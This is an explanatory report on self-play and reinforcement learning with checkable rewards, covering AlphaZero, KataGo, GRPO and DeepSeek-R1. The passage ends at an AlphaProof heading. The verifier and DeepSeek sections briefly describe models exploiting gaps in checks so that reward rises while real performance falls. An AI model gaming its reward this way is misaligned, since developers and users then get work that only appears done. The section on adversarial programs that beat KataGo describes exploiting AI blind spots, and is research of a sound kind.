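# Self-play and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks as sources of AI training experience beyond human data

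## What is self-generated experience, and why does it matter for how far AI software can improve?

Self-generated experience is training data that an AI system produces by acting, playing or attempting tasks, rather than data recorded from people. A chess program that plays millions of games against copies of itself and learns from the results is training on self-generated experience. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, trains on human data when it learns to predict the next word of books and web pages. Developers of today's strongest systems train them first on human text, then on their own attempts at tasks whose answers a program can check.

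Human writing is finite and contains only what people have already worked out. An AI that learns from its own practice can, at least in principle, keep generating new experience and discover things people haven't. Some researchers therefore expect practice to make AI much more capable than people. If they are right, AI could improve a great deal without any new chips.

### The basic terms

Training data is the material a program learns from. A phone keyboard, for example, learned to suggest the next word from messages people typed. The program that learns is now almost always a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic with many adjustable numbers called weights. A photo app that gathers all the pictures of one person uses a neural network, which takes in the pixels of a photo and outputs a guess about who is in it. During training, an algorithm compares the guess with the right answer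 and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the guess better. After enough pictures the guesses are good, even though no programmer described what the person looks like.

Someone has to supply the right answers for that, but reinforcement learning (RL) doesn't need them. RL is training by trial and error, in which behaviour that earns a higher reward becomes more likely. A dog learns in much the same way when it gets a biscuit for sitting and so sits more often. The reward is a number that measures how well an attempt went, like the score in a pinball game. A pinball score doesn't show which flipper moves earned it, and a good part of the work in RL is figuring out which actions led to the reward.

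A policy is the rule by which a system chooses its next move or next word. In the systems discussed here, the policy is a neural network that takes in the current situation and gives a probability for each available action. Suppose the network gives a chess move a 20% chance in a certain position, and games that include the move go better than average. Training then adjusts the network's weights to raise that chance to, say, 21%, and learning by RL consists mostly of a very large number of corrections of that size.

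The reward often comes from a verifier, a procedure that scores an attempt. A combination lock is an everyday verifier because it opens only for the right number, no matter who dials it or how they found it. In AI, the verifier may be the rules of a game, a set of software tests, or a proof checker, a program that confirms every step of a mathematical proof. Checking an answer often takes far less work than finding one. According to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, developers can use this difference by having a model produce many maths problems, using a checker to discard whatever fails, and keeping the rest as training data for future models.

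Self-play is training in which a system's opponents or problems come from itself or copies of itself. It is similar to two sisters learning table tennis only by playing each other. When one learns a new serve, the other gets harder practice, and neither needs a coach. The standard example is AlphaZero, a program from Google's AI lab DeepMind that learned chess and Go this way.

### Silver and Sutton's argument

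David Silver and Richard Sutton made the best-known case for building AI on self-generated experience in their 2025 paper, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They argued that experience will become the main source of improvement in AI and will eventually dwarf the human data that today's systems use. Both have spent their careers on reinforcement learning (RL). Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for founding the modern field, and Silver, once his doctoral student, led RL research at DeepMind.

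They first argue that in mathematics, coding and science, AI developers have already used most of the sources good enough to improve a strong system, or soon will. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) forecast a similar shortage for text in general. They estimated the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and expected language models to use all of it between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued.

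That forecast covers only public text, and developers have responded to scarcity by buying more data. Their spending on outside data has risen to billions of dollars a year, according to Transformer. In a typical purchase of the new kind, described in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), OpenAI reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models for its systems to learn from. Human data has become expensive, which doesn't mean it is running out. But Silver and Sutton's claim is narrower than the forecast, because they count only data that can still teach the system something. Buying more data does less to address their claim, since the supply of useful data shrinks as the system improves, much as a chess beginner can learn from any club player's games but a grandmaster from very few.

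Imitation also has a limit, because records of existing human knowledge don't contain new theorems and technologies. Silver and Sutton give the example of a system that learned to reason from human thought of 5,000 years ago, which might have explained a physical problem through spirits. One that learned from the thought of 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People moved from each way of thinking to the next by making hypotheses and running experiments, but a perfect imitator would have kept the one it learned. Silver and Sutton think human ratings impose a similar limit. If an expert scores a system's proposal before anyone has tried it, the system cannot learn a strategy that the expert undervalues, so they want rewards that measure an action's consequences.

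Silver and Sutton write only that imitation "likely cannot" reach superhuman intelligence across many important tasks, and it would be too strong to call this impossible. A model that has learned from everybody's writing can combine things that no single person knows. Its limit is then all of human knowledge plus whatever follows from combining it, and nobody knows how high that limit is. Forethought uses the term "human-quality ceiling" for the level of the best training data available from human experts and their work. It suggests that a model could get past this ceiling by thinking about a problem for much longer than usual and then training on the result. This would not require a laboratory or a game board, but the result would still be self-generated data, so it supports Silver and Sutton's general conclusion at least as much as it counts against it.

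Silver and Sutton argue that an improving learner will quickly outstrip any static procedure for generating data, so the missing data can't be produced all at once by, for example, having a program write ten million exercises. A program can generate long-division problems indefinitely, but a learner that has mastered long division gains nothing more from them. In a later interview, Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton and a former student, Khurram Javed, go further and call synthetic data "a big mistake". They argue that the world is vastly more complex than any simulator, so a learner has to keep updating its picture of it.

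This is in slight tension with the 2025 essay, which mostly cites successes inside simulators. The two positions are compatible if we distinguish simulators that are complete from those that stand in for something else. Chess consists entirely of its rules, so a program that has mastered the simulated game has mastered chess, but a simulated factory leaves out parts of the real one.

When human records and static exercises both fall short, the remaining source of data is the system's own interaction with something that responds to it. This data can improve as the system does, because a stronger system attempts harder things and gets into situations that a weaker one never reached. The essay's main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that writes mathematical proofs in a formal language. AlphaProof started from about 100,000 formal proofs that human mathematicians had written over many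 years. Its RL algorithm then generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker, and the program went on to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school pupils.

AlphaProof did not learn from scratch, and Silver and Sutton don't require a system to. They note in a footnote that experience and human data are not exact opposites. A dog learns entirely from experience, but that experience includes people. A user's report that a cake tasted good is both human feedback and a measured consequence.

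According to Silver and Sutton, researchers turned to human text for its breadth. Reinforcement learning programs had matched or beaten people at backgammon, Go and the video game StarCraft II, but always inside a simulator with one precisely defined reward, and the approach did not carry over to open-ended problems. In moving to human text, though, researchers gave up a program's ability to discover things for itself. Silver and Sutton want both breadth and discovery. They envisage agents, programs that take many actions in pursuit of a goal, learning from a continuous stream of events over months or years. These agents would run experiments through laboratory equipment and ordinary software, and would plan with a world model, a learned predictor of what their actions will lead to.

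That last part is a forecast, and AlphaProof is weaker evidence for it than for the earlier steps, because AlphaProof had a perfect verifier. *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*, The Decoder's article on the essay, raised the concern that the reasoning models of the time had become much better at maths but not necessarily at knowledge or creative tasks. Silver and Sutton add that AI can gain experience of the physical world only as fast as events there happen. A drug trial, for example, cannot finish overnight however clever the designer. They say this may naturally slow AI's improvement of itself.

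Investors have backed the idea regardless. *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Silver left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that aims to reach superintelligence through RL, and that investors valued it at $5 billion in April 2026.

### Why forecasters care

In a software intelligence explosion, AI would improve AI software, the better software would speed up the next improvement, and progress would accelerate while hardware stayed fixed. How far this could go depends on how many orders of magnitude (OOMs, or factors of ten) AI software could still improve before reaching the limits of what any software could do on given hardware. Davidson and Houlden (2025), whose estimate feeds into Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), put the limits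 of learning efficiency 4 to 10 OOMs above the human brain, or ten thousand to ten billion times better. Part of that gap comes from better data than a human life provides.

Nobody can collect data of that quality from people, so AI would have to produce it. Most software progress so far may have come from better data rather than new algorithms, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

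### Three meanings of "efficient"

A range like 4 to 10 orders of magnitude is hard to interpret without knowing which resource the learner uses efficiently. Training uses experience, computation and material from people, and using less of one may require more of another.

Experience efficiency, which researchers often call sample efficiency, is how much skill a learner gains per game, attempt or hour of experience. Transformer gives the example of a teenager learning to drive, who needs about 20 hours of practice, many orders of magnitude less than the robotaxi company Waymo needed to train its cars.

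Compute efficiency is how much skill a learner gains per FLOP (one arithmetic operation on a computer). The count includes the FLOPs used to produce the experience, which matters a good deal for self-play because the computer has to play each game before it can learn from it.

Human-data efficiency is how much skill a learner gains per unit of data that people supply.

Here is an invented example. Three programs learn the same board game and stop when they reach the same strength.

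| Program | Games recorded from people | Games it plays itself | Total computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 | 0 | 10^15 FLOP |
| B | 100 | 1,000,000 | 10^18 FLOP |
| C | 100 | 1,000 | 10^19 FLOP |

Suppose program A learns only from human games, while program B studies a few human games and then practises against itself. B needs a hundredth of the human data that A does, so its human-data efficiency is a hundred times better. But B goes through about a hundred times as many games in total and uses a thousand times as much computation, so its experience efficiency and compute efficiency are much worse. B would look like a breakthrough if judged only on human data, but it might not if the cost of electricity were included.

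Program C analyses each game at enormous length and needs only 1,100 games in total, about a ninth as many as A. It therefore has the best experience efficiency of the three, but its compute efficiency is the worst, at one ten-thousandth of A's. A learner can thus become more like a person in how little practice it needs while needing more compute.

The human-data column also omits the rules of the game, which people wrote and which serve as the verifier for B and C. This hardly matters for a board game, since the rules fit on a page. It matters more for other tasks, where a system may use very few human examples and still depend on a lot of human labour. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, a company that builds practice environments for AI developers. He told Transformer that a shortage of human experts heavily constrains this work.

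AlphaProof follows B's pattern, with a thousand machine-made proofs for every human one. This shows how far a system can stretch a small stock of human data, but not that it learned much from each proof. If anything, the large number of proofs suggests that it learned little from each. Silver and Sutton's argument is likewise about where data can come from once human data runs out, whereas the headroom estimates are about how much skill a given amount of computation can produce. The central question is therefore whether self-generated experience makes learning more efficient than the brain's, per attempt or per FLOP, or mainly raises human-data efficiency by substituting computation for human data.

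When Sutton left an earlier company in July 2026 to found Oak Lab with Javed, he called current deep-learning methods (those based on large neural networks) "weak and inefficient" and in need of fundamentally new ideas (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). Oak Lab aims to build an agent that learns in real time on about 20 watts, roughly the power of a human brain.

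## How does self-play turn computation into training data?

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and the player who controls more of the board wins. DeepMind's AlphaGo, the first program to beat a world champion at Go, started from records of human games. Its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from the rules alone. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues gave its neural network random weights and had the program play itself for three days (*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*). It then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. AlphaZero, a more general version of the same algorithm that also plays chess and shogi (Japanese chess), followed two months later.

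A player who looks ahead usually finds better moves than one who goes by first impressions, and looking ahead takes only computation. Both programs therefore look ahead to find a good move, and then train their networks to pick that move without looking ahead.

### Looking ahead with a tree search

For any position, AlphaGo Zero's network outputs a probability for every possible move and a number, v, that predicts the result for the player whose turn it is. The move probabilities are called the policy, or p. A v of +1 means a certain win and −1 a certain loss. Both p and v are initial estimates, made without looking ahead at future moves.

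To improve on it, the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search. The tree starts at the current position and branches with every possible move and reply. It is too big to explore completely, so the search adds one position at a time. In each simulation, the program follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position it has not yet examined, which the network evaluates once. The program then updates the visit count and average value of each move along its path.

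At every branch, the program follows the move a with the highest score:

score(a) = Q(a) + k · P(a) · √N / (1 + N(a))

Q(a) is the average value of the positions that the search has reached through move a. P(a) is the network's probability for the move, N(a) is its number of visits, N is the total number of visits to all the moves at that branch, and k is a constant that sets how widely the search explores. While a move has few visits, the second part of the score is large and the search relies mostly on the network's probability. As its visits increase, that part shrinks and the choice depends mostly on the average value.

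AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations per move, which took about 0.4 seconds, and then chose a move based on how often the search had visited each one. For the first 30 moves of a training game, it picked at random in proportion to these visit counts so that the games would differ. It also added random noise to the network's move probabilities at the start of each search so that any move might be tried.

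### One position in numbers

Suppose a position has three reasonable moves. Move A captures a stone, and the network gives it a probability of 60%. Move B gets 30%, and move C, a quiet defensive move, gets 10%. But capturing the stone lets the opponent take a larger group two moves later, and C prevents this. Suppose also that the search finds average values of −0.2 for A, 0 for B and +0.4 for C, and that k is 1. In a real search the averages change as the tree grows, but fixed ones make the arithmetic easier to follow.

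| Move | Network's probability (p) | Average value (Q) | Visits | New training target (π) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | −0.2 | 9 | 0.09 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.0 | 7 | 0.07 |
| C | 0.10 | +0.4 | 84 | 0.84 |

The first few simulations go to A and B because their probabilities are higher. The search first visits C within seven simulations, and most of the remaining simulations then go to C. After 100 simulations, the score is 0.40 for A (−0.2 + 0.6 × 10/10), about 0.38 for B and about 0.41 for C, so the next simulation goes to C again. Dividing each visit count by 100 gives the new target, π.

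The target π is better than the network's own probabilities p. If the program picked its moves by p, the average value would be 0.6 × (−0.2) + 0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.4 = −0.08. If it picked them by π, the average would be about +0.32. In a game without draws, these averages correspond to winning 46% and 66% of the time.

The same network produced both sets of numbers. It overrated A at first but gave a sounder value two moves later, when the larger group had been captured. Positions near the end of a game are easier still to evaluate, and at the end the rules give the exact result. The search carries this later, more accurate information back to the earlier position.

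This fails if the network also misjudges the later positions, because the target will then contain the same mistake. Silver and colleagues write only that the search "usually" selects much stronger moves.

### Training on the search

When a game ends, the program stores every position in it with the search's target π and the final result z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost. (AlphaZero also uses 0 for a draw.) Training then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from what the search and the game produced:

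l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error of the predicted result. In the second, π · log p is the sum, over all moves, of each move's target times the natural logarithm of the network's probability for that move. The second term is smallest when p equals π. In the third, θ stands for all the network's weights, ‖θ‖² is the sum of their squares, and c is a small constant, 0.0001 in AlphaGo Zero. This term penalises large weights, which helps keep the network from memorising particular games.

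Suppose the network predicted v = −0.1 in the invented position and the program won. The first term is then (1 + 0.1)² = 1.21. The second is 2.06, and it would fall to 0.55 if the network's probabilities matched the target. A single update makes only a tiny part of this improvement.

After many updates, the network gives C a high probability before any search. The next search can then spend its simulations on the opponent's best replies to C, so it reaches more moves ahead than the last one did. Similarly, a child first works out 7 × 8 by adding up sevens, then remembers the answer and later uses it as one step in a long multiplication.

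Researchers call this pattern expert iteration, a name from 2017 work by Thomas Anthony, Zheng Tian and David Barber on the board game Hex. The expert is the slow search, and the apprentice is the fast network that learns to imitate it. A better apprentice then makes the next expert stronger.

Running the expert takes up most of the computation. In the three-day run, training went through about 1.4 billion positions (700,000 batches of 2,048). If a game lasts about 200 moves, the 4.9 million games of self-play required about 1.6 trillion network evaluations, or about a thousand for every position used in training. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero used 5,000 of Google's AI chips, called TPUs, to play the games and only 64 newer ones to train the network.

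### How strong the programs became

AlphaGo Zero had two training runs, the second with a larger network. Both runs used 64 graphics chips (GPUs) to train the network. AlphaZero had a separate run for each game, with 800 simulations per move.

| Program | Self-play games | Training time | Match result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, smaller network | 4.9 million | 3 days | 100–0 against the AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol |
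| AlphaGo Zero, larger network | 29 million | 40 days | 89–11 against AlphaGo Master |
| AlphaZero, chess | 44 million | 9 hours | 28 wins, 72 draws, no losses against Stockfish |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses against Elmo |
| AlphaZero, Go | 21 million | 34 hours | 60–40 against the 3-day AlphaGo Zero |

Stockfish and Elmo were champion programs that relied on evaluation rules refined by hand. AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions per second to Stockfish's 70 million, so its network must have been much better at choosing which lines to examine. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, calls AlphaZero the first program to show that one design can be both general and strong.

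Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design as AlphaGo Zero's to imitate moves from human games. It predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught network (54.3% correct against 49.0%). But the self-taught network predicted the winners of those games with less error (0.177 against 0.207), and with search it beat the human-trained network within 24 hours of starting to train. This is a fair test of imitation, though the human-trained network had no self-play training.

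AlphaGo Master, the second comparison, began from human games and then improved by self-play with the same algorithm as AlphaGo Zero. On the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games, Master reached 4,858 and AlphaGo Zero 5,185. Master also used input features that people had designed by hand, so we can't tell how much of the gap came from starting with human games. The result does show that a program can reach the top level of play without them.

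After 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero's network had an Elo rating of only 3,055 without search, slightly below the AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015. Looking ahead during the game added more than 2,000 points.

### How a closed system can learn anything

The rules of Go already determine the best move in every position, and the program receives no new facts while it plays, so it seems odd that it could learn anything. This looks like a paradox under classical information theory, in which a fixed calculation cannot add information to its input. The rules of chess fit into a few hundred bytes, and the training algorithm is short too, yet AlphaZero ended up with a large network full of chess knowledge.

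Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, trace the paradox to an assumption that the learner has unlimited computation. The clues in a printed sudoku determine its solution, so a mind that instantly saw all their consequences would learn nothing by solving it, but anyone else would. The paper defines epiplexity as the amount of structure that a learner with limited computation can extract from data.

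To measure it, take some data X and a limit T on computing time. Among all programs that can predict the data within that limit, find the program P with the smallest total of

|P| + E[log 1/P(X)]

Here |P| is the length of the program in bits, and P(X) is the probability the program gives to the data. The second part is therefore the average number of bits still needed to record the data with the program's help. The length of the best program is the epiplexity. The second part, called time-bounded entropy, is what still looks random to this learner. A page of coin flips has high entropy and almost no epiplexity, because no program predicts it better than a very short one that gives heads and tails equal probability.

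Finzi and colleagues tested the idea on rows of 64 black or white cells. A fixed rule sets each cell's next colour from its own colour and those of its two neighbours, and language models had to predict the row after 48 steps. Under rule 15, the models quickly learned the little there was to learn. Under rule 30, the outcome looked random and they learned nothing. Under rule 54, they kept improving throughout training, and the measured epiplexity was high. All three rules are equally short and take the same amount of computation to run, so computation can create a lot of learnable structure, a little, or none.

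Chess and Go evidently resemble rule 54. A short program could play chess perfectly by following every line of play to the end, but the time it needs grows exponentially with the size of the board. A program that must move within a minute needs shortcuts, such as estimating the worth of a rook or the danger of an exposed king. These shortcuts follow from the rules, but finding them takes a great deal of calculation, which self-play does.

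I find no measurement behind this last step, however.

Finzi and colleagues argue by analogy with their experiments, and they warn that counting a network's weights overstates how much it has learned. Epiplexity also measures the amount of structure, whether or not that structure is useful. In Go, the result of each game steers the network towards structure that helps it win.

### What Go supplies

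A program that teaches itself Go has exact rules, a simulator that takes little compute to run, an unambiguous result and an opponent that is always at the right level. Removing these one at a time shows what each contributes.

Without exact rules, the search would look ahead into positions that can never occur and train the network to choose moves that lead to them. Human scoring in Go is ambiguous if the players stop before settling their boundaries, so Silver and colleagues trained AlphaGo Zero with Tromp-Taylor rules, which a computer can apply to any final board. A later DeepMind program, MuZero, learns its own model of what follows from each move and searches with that, but it still needs to practise in a real game that applies the rules correctly.

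A program can try moves on a simulated board at almost no expense and take back any of them. If a robot learning to stack dishes needed a minute for every try, 1,600 tries for a single decision would take more than 26 hours, and the robot couldn't undo any breakage. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, hoped that similar techniques would carry over to structured problems such as protein folding. DeepMind later succeeded at protein folding, but mainly by training on protein structures that laboratories had measured.

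Self-play can work even when luck affects the result of each game. It has produced strong programs for backgammon and poker because luck averages out over many games. A biased result is much worse. If the scorer always gave Black ten points too many, the program would learn to exploit the mistake, and more games would only strengthen the habit. A task such as writing a poem has no agreed result, so z is missing from the loss function and nothing corrects the network's predictions. This is part of why, as Silver and Sutton observed, self-play did not spread from simulators to open-ended problems.

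The result of a game carries little information when the opponent is much stronger or weaker than the learner. It yields one bit if the learner has a 50% chance of winning, but only about 0.08 bits if the chance is 99%. In self-play, the opponent improves exactly as fast as the learner, so the games stay close. When researchers trained a new network against a finished Go champion, the network lost almost every game at first, and they had to start it against weaker versions of the champion. Difficulty alone is not enough either, because a program rewarded only for setting hard prediction problems can produce random bytes (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, 2026).

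### Blind spots

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learns by the same loop as AlphaZero with some additions. Its network also predicts the opponent's next move and which player will own each point of the board. These extra predictions give it much more feedback from each game than the win or loss alone. According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022), such changes made KataGo several orders of magnitude more efficient than an earlier open-source program, in both the number of games and the computation it needed.

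Wang and colleagues then trained a second program, an adversary, solely to beat KataGo. They used nearly the same algorithm, but the adversary played a fixed copy of KataGo instead of itself, and its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. With less than 14% of KataGo's training computation, the adversary won over 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It still won 72% when KataGo searched ten million positions per move.

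Most amateur Go players can beat the adversary. It defeats KataGo by luring it into forming a large ring of stones, then capturing the ring when KataGo fails to protect it. Human experts have learned the trick and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

This is surprising because, in theory, idealised self-play ends in a strategy that nobody can exploit. But a real program trains only on the positions that it and its copies tend to create. If neither side ever builds a ring, neither learns to defend one, and the win rate doesn't reveal the gap. Similarly, two sisters who learn table tennis only from each other can become excellent and still lose to a serve that neither has ever tried.

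Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) examined three repairs in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* KataGo's developer had already tried the first, starting a small share of self-play games from positions that contain the ring. The new KataGo defended well against the original adversary, but a retrained adversary used a variation of the ring to win 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo ran 65,536 simulations per move. Another adversary got KataGo to give away two stones needlessly and won 91% of games against a December 2023 version that ran fewer simulations per move.

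For the second repair, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against an adversary, then trained a new adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. The final KataGo rarely lost to the adversaries it had practised against. But a new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computation used to train KataGo, beat it in 81% of games at 512 simulations per move, again with a ring. These rings look much alike to people, and a novice can learn the defence from a short explanation. KataGo seems to have learned a defence against each kind of ring without learning what they have in common.

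The third repair replaced KataGo's neural network with a different type, a vision transformer, but the ring attack beat that too. The type of network was evidently not the cause, so Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play itself. A copy of the learner is always at the right level, which keeps the games informative, but it also has the same habits and makes the same mistakes. The researchers have not tested this explanation directly. If it is right, more self-play of the same kind will not remove the blind spots, and the program will need opponents that play differently from it.

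## How are language models trained on tasks whose answers can be checked?

Self-play in Go keeps the difficulty at the model's level, but a language model working on a maths problem has no opponent to do this. It can still get a clear result if a program can check its answer. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model using rewards from such a program, called a verifier, instead of human ratings. Developers collect problems with checkable answers, have the model attempt each one many times, and adjust its weights to make the successful attempts more likely.

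### One round of training

One training question might be how many whole numbers from 1 to 99 are divisible by 6 or 8. There are 16 multiples of 6 and 12 multiples of 8, but 4 numbers are multiples of both, so the answer is 24. It is easy to forget the overlap and answer 28. The developer stores the question and the number 24, without a worked solution.

Training starts from a model already pretrained on a vast amount of human text. AlphaGo Zero could start from random weights because even random play produces a winner. A language model with random weights would produce gibberish and practically never reach 24, so it would have nothing to learn from.

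The model now writes, say, eight attempts. It picks each token at random according to its own probabilities, so the attempts differ. Some subtract the overlap and others don't. The verifier checks only the final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is 24 and 0 otherwise.

Just as AlphaZero's network predicts the result of a game, PPO, an older RL method for language models, trains a second network to predict the reward of an unfinished attempt. That network is usually about as large as the model itself, and its job is hard because the model may later take back what it has written. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese AI company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, needs no second network. It compares each attempt with the others at the same problem and calculates an advantage:

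A = (r − mean) / std

Here r is the attempt's reward, and the mean and standard deviation (a measure of spread) are those of the whole group's rewards.

If 2 of the 8 attempts are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in the two correct attempts and lowers it for those in the other six. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so if a correct attempt includes a pointless detour, training makes the detour more likely too. But over many attempts, subtracting the overlap is associated with correct answers much more consistently than any particular detour is.

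The update itself maximises the average, over all attempts, of

min(ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A) − β·D

The ratio ρ is the attempt's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that generated it. The clip function keeps this ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2, a correct attempt stops influencing the weights once it has become 20% more likely, which limits how much a lucky guess can change the model. D measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy, and β sets the strength of the penalty for that drift.

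### Matching problems to the model

The advantages depend only on how many attempts succeed:

| Correct attempts out of 8 | Advantage of each correct attempt | Advantage of each wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none |

When all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. (The standard deviation is also zero, so the software adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.) The model then learns nothing from the eight attempts, and the computation used to generate them is wasted.

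Hard problems need many attempts. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has only a 28% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts, but a 73% chance in 64. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and at start-ups that build training tasks. Several wanted tasks that the model solves at least 2 or 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts, and one suggested dropping a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time. A success rate of zero is suspicious, because it can mean that the task contains a mistake, not just that it is too hard.

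Developers also want problems of varying difficulty, so that those the model can't yet solve become useful as it improves. Someone has to assemble this range of problems, unless the model can write suitable ones itself.

### Exact answers, software tests and proof checkers

Comparing a final answer with a stored one takes almost no computation, but someone must already know the answer. This check also gives full marks to bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a model that guesses is right about twice in eight attempts, and each lucky guess gets the same +1.73 as a reasoned answer.

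Software tests run the model's program on various inputs and check what it does. They can accept a solution nobody had thought of, but they cover only the cases their writers anticipated. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe collecting 7,655 problems from two programming-contest sites that keep their tests private, so they had an earlier model write candidate tests. They removed those that known correct programs failed and selected ones that caught known incorrect programs. Even tests written for real software can be poor. According to Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of real programming bugs for evaluating models, and a check of 138 of its problems found substantial faults in 59.4%. Passing tests also doesn't show that a program is well designed.

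A proof checker such as Lean confirms every step, so a model gets no reward for a lucky guess. The checker needs a precise statement but no known answer, so it could reward a proof of something nobody has proved before. Guo and colleagues left proofs out of their training because they had no reliable way to mark proofs in ordinary language. Lean avoids this difficulty, but someone must first translate each problem into its formal language. If the translation is slightly wrong, the model gets full credit for proving a different statement.

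All three save people from marking millions of attempts. They also reward whatever passes the check, so a model may learn to exploit any gap in it.

### DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI's o1 model, released in 2024, started the current wave of RL on maths and coding problems, but OpenAI did not publish its training method. In January 2025, DeepSeek published a method and a model, the first open demonstration of RLVR at scale. Much stronger models have since surpassed the model's scores, but DeepSeek's published method remains the standard reference for how the training works.

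R1-Zero is the purest version of this training. Guo and colleagues started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion weights, and gave it no worked solutions to imitate. They told it only to write out its reasoning and then its answer. The reward gave equal weight to a correct answer and to following that format. The model made 16 attempts at each of 32 problems per training step, or about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 steps.

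On the 2024 AIME, an American contest for strong secondary-school pupils, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer from many attempts raised it to 86.7%. Both 77.9% and 86.7% are above the average human contestant's score. On another set of maths problems, accuracy on the hardest level rose from about 55% to 90%, while accuracy on the easier levels reached 90 to 95% early and stayed there.

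R1-Zero also began writing much longer solutions, although it was not rewarded for length. As the model went back over its own work, words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" was almost absent early on and became common only after step 8,000. The change was partly spontaneous, as it is often described, because nobody supplied examples of backtracking during this training. But at step 8,200 the researchers doubled the maximum length of an attempt to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and length jumped then. The pretraining text also contained a great deal of mathematical reasoning, including web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. Researchers still dispute how much RLVR adds new abilities and how much it brings out ones the pretrained model already had.

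R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek first trained the base model on a few thousand readable examples and then ran RL. It next trained on about 800,000 examples, mostly the model's own correct solutions, and ended with a second round of RL. That round also used reward models, neural networks trained to predict which answers people prefer.

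| Test | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (maths) | 77.9% | 79.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.8% | 71.5% |
| Codeforces (programming contests, rating) | 1,444 | 2,029 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests, win rate) | 24.7% | 87.6% |

The extra stages barely changed the maths score and slightly lowered the science score, but they greatly improved the model's responses to ordinary requests. Rewards from a verifier had evidently done little to improve those responses. DeepSeek used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of the second round's 1,700 steps, because with longer training the model's reward could keep rising while its performance on programming problems fell.

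The RL and the steps around it took 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. This is cheap, but the figure excludes the cost of pretraining the base model, and the method would not have worked without that model.

Later developers kept the basic loop and changed the details of GRPO. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to problems that the model almost always or almost never solves. With one success in eight attempts, for example, the total size of the advantages is 66% of what it is when half the attempts succeed, compared with 44% without the division. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) explains two popular variants by how they handle this standard deviation. Dr. GRPO does not divide by it, and DAPO discards groups in which it is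 zero.

Many developers have also dropped the penalty for drifting from the reference model. *AgentMath* (2025) did so to encourage exploration, and raised the upper clipping limit so that unlikely but useful tokens could gain probability faster. According to *PrAg-PO* (2026), most RL software now weights every token equally, whereas the original GRPO weighted every attempt equally, so each token in a longer attempt counted for less.

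The tasks have changed more than the training method. DeepSeek's R1 could not use a search engine or a calculator, and DeepSeek did little RL on software engineering because the tests took too long to run. Developers now train models on long tasks that require running code, searching documents and operating other programs.

### AlphaProof

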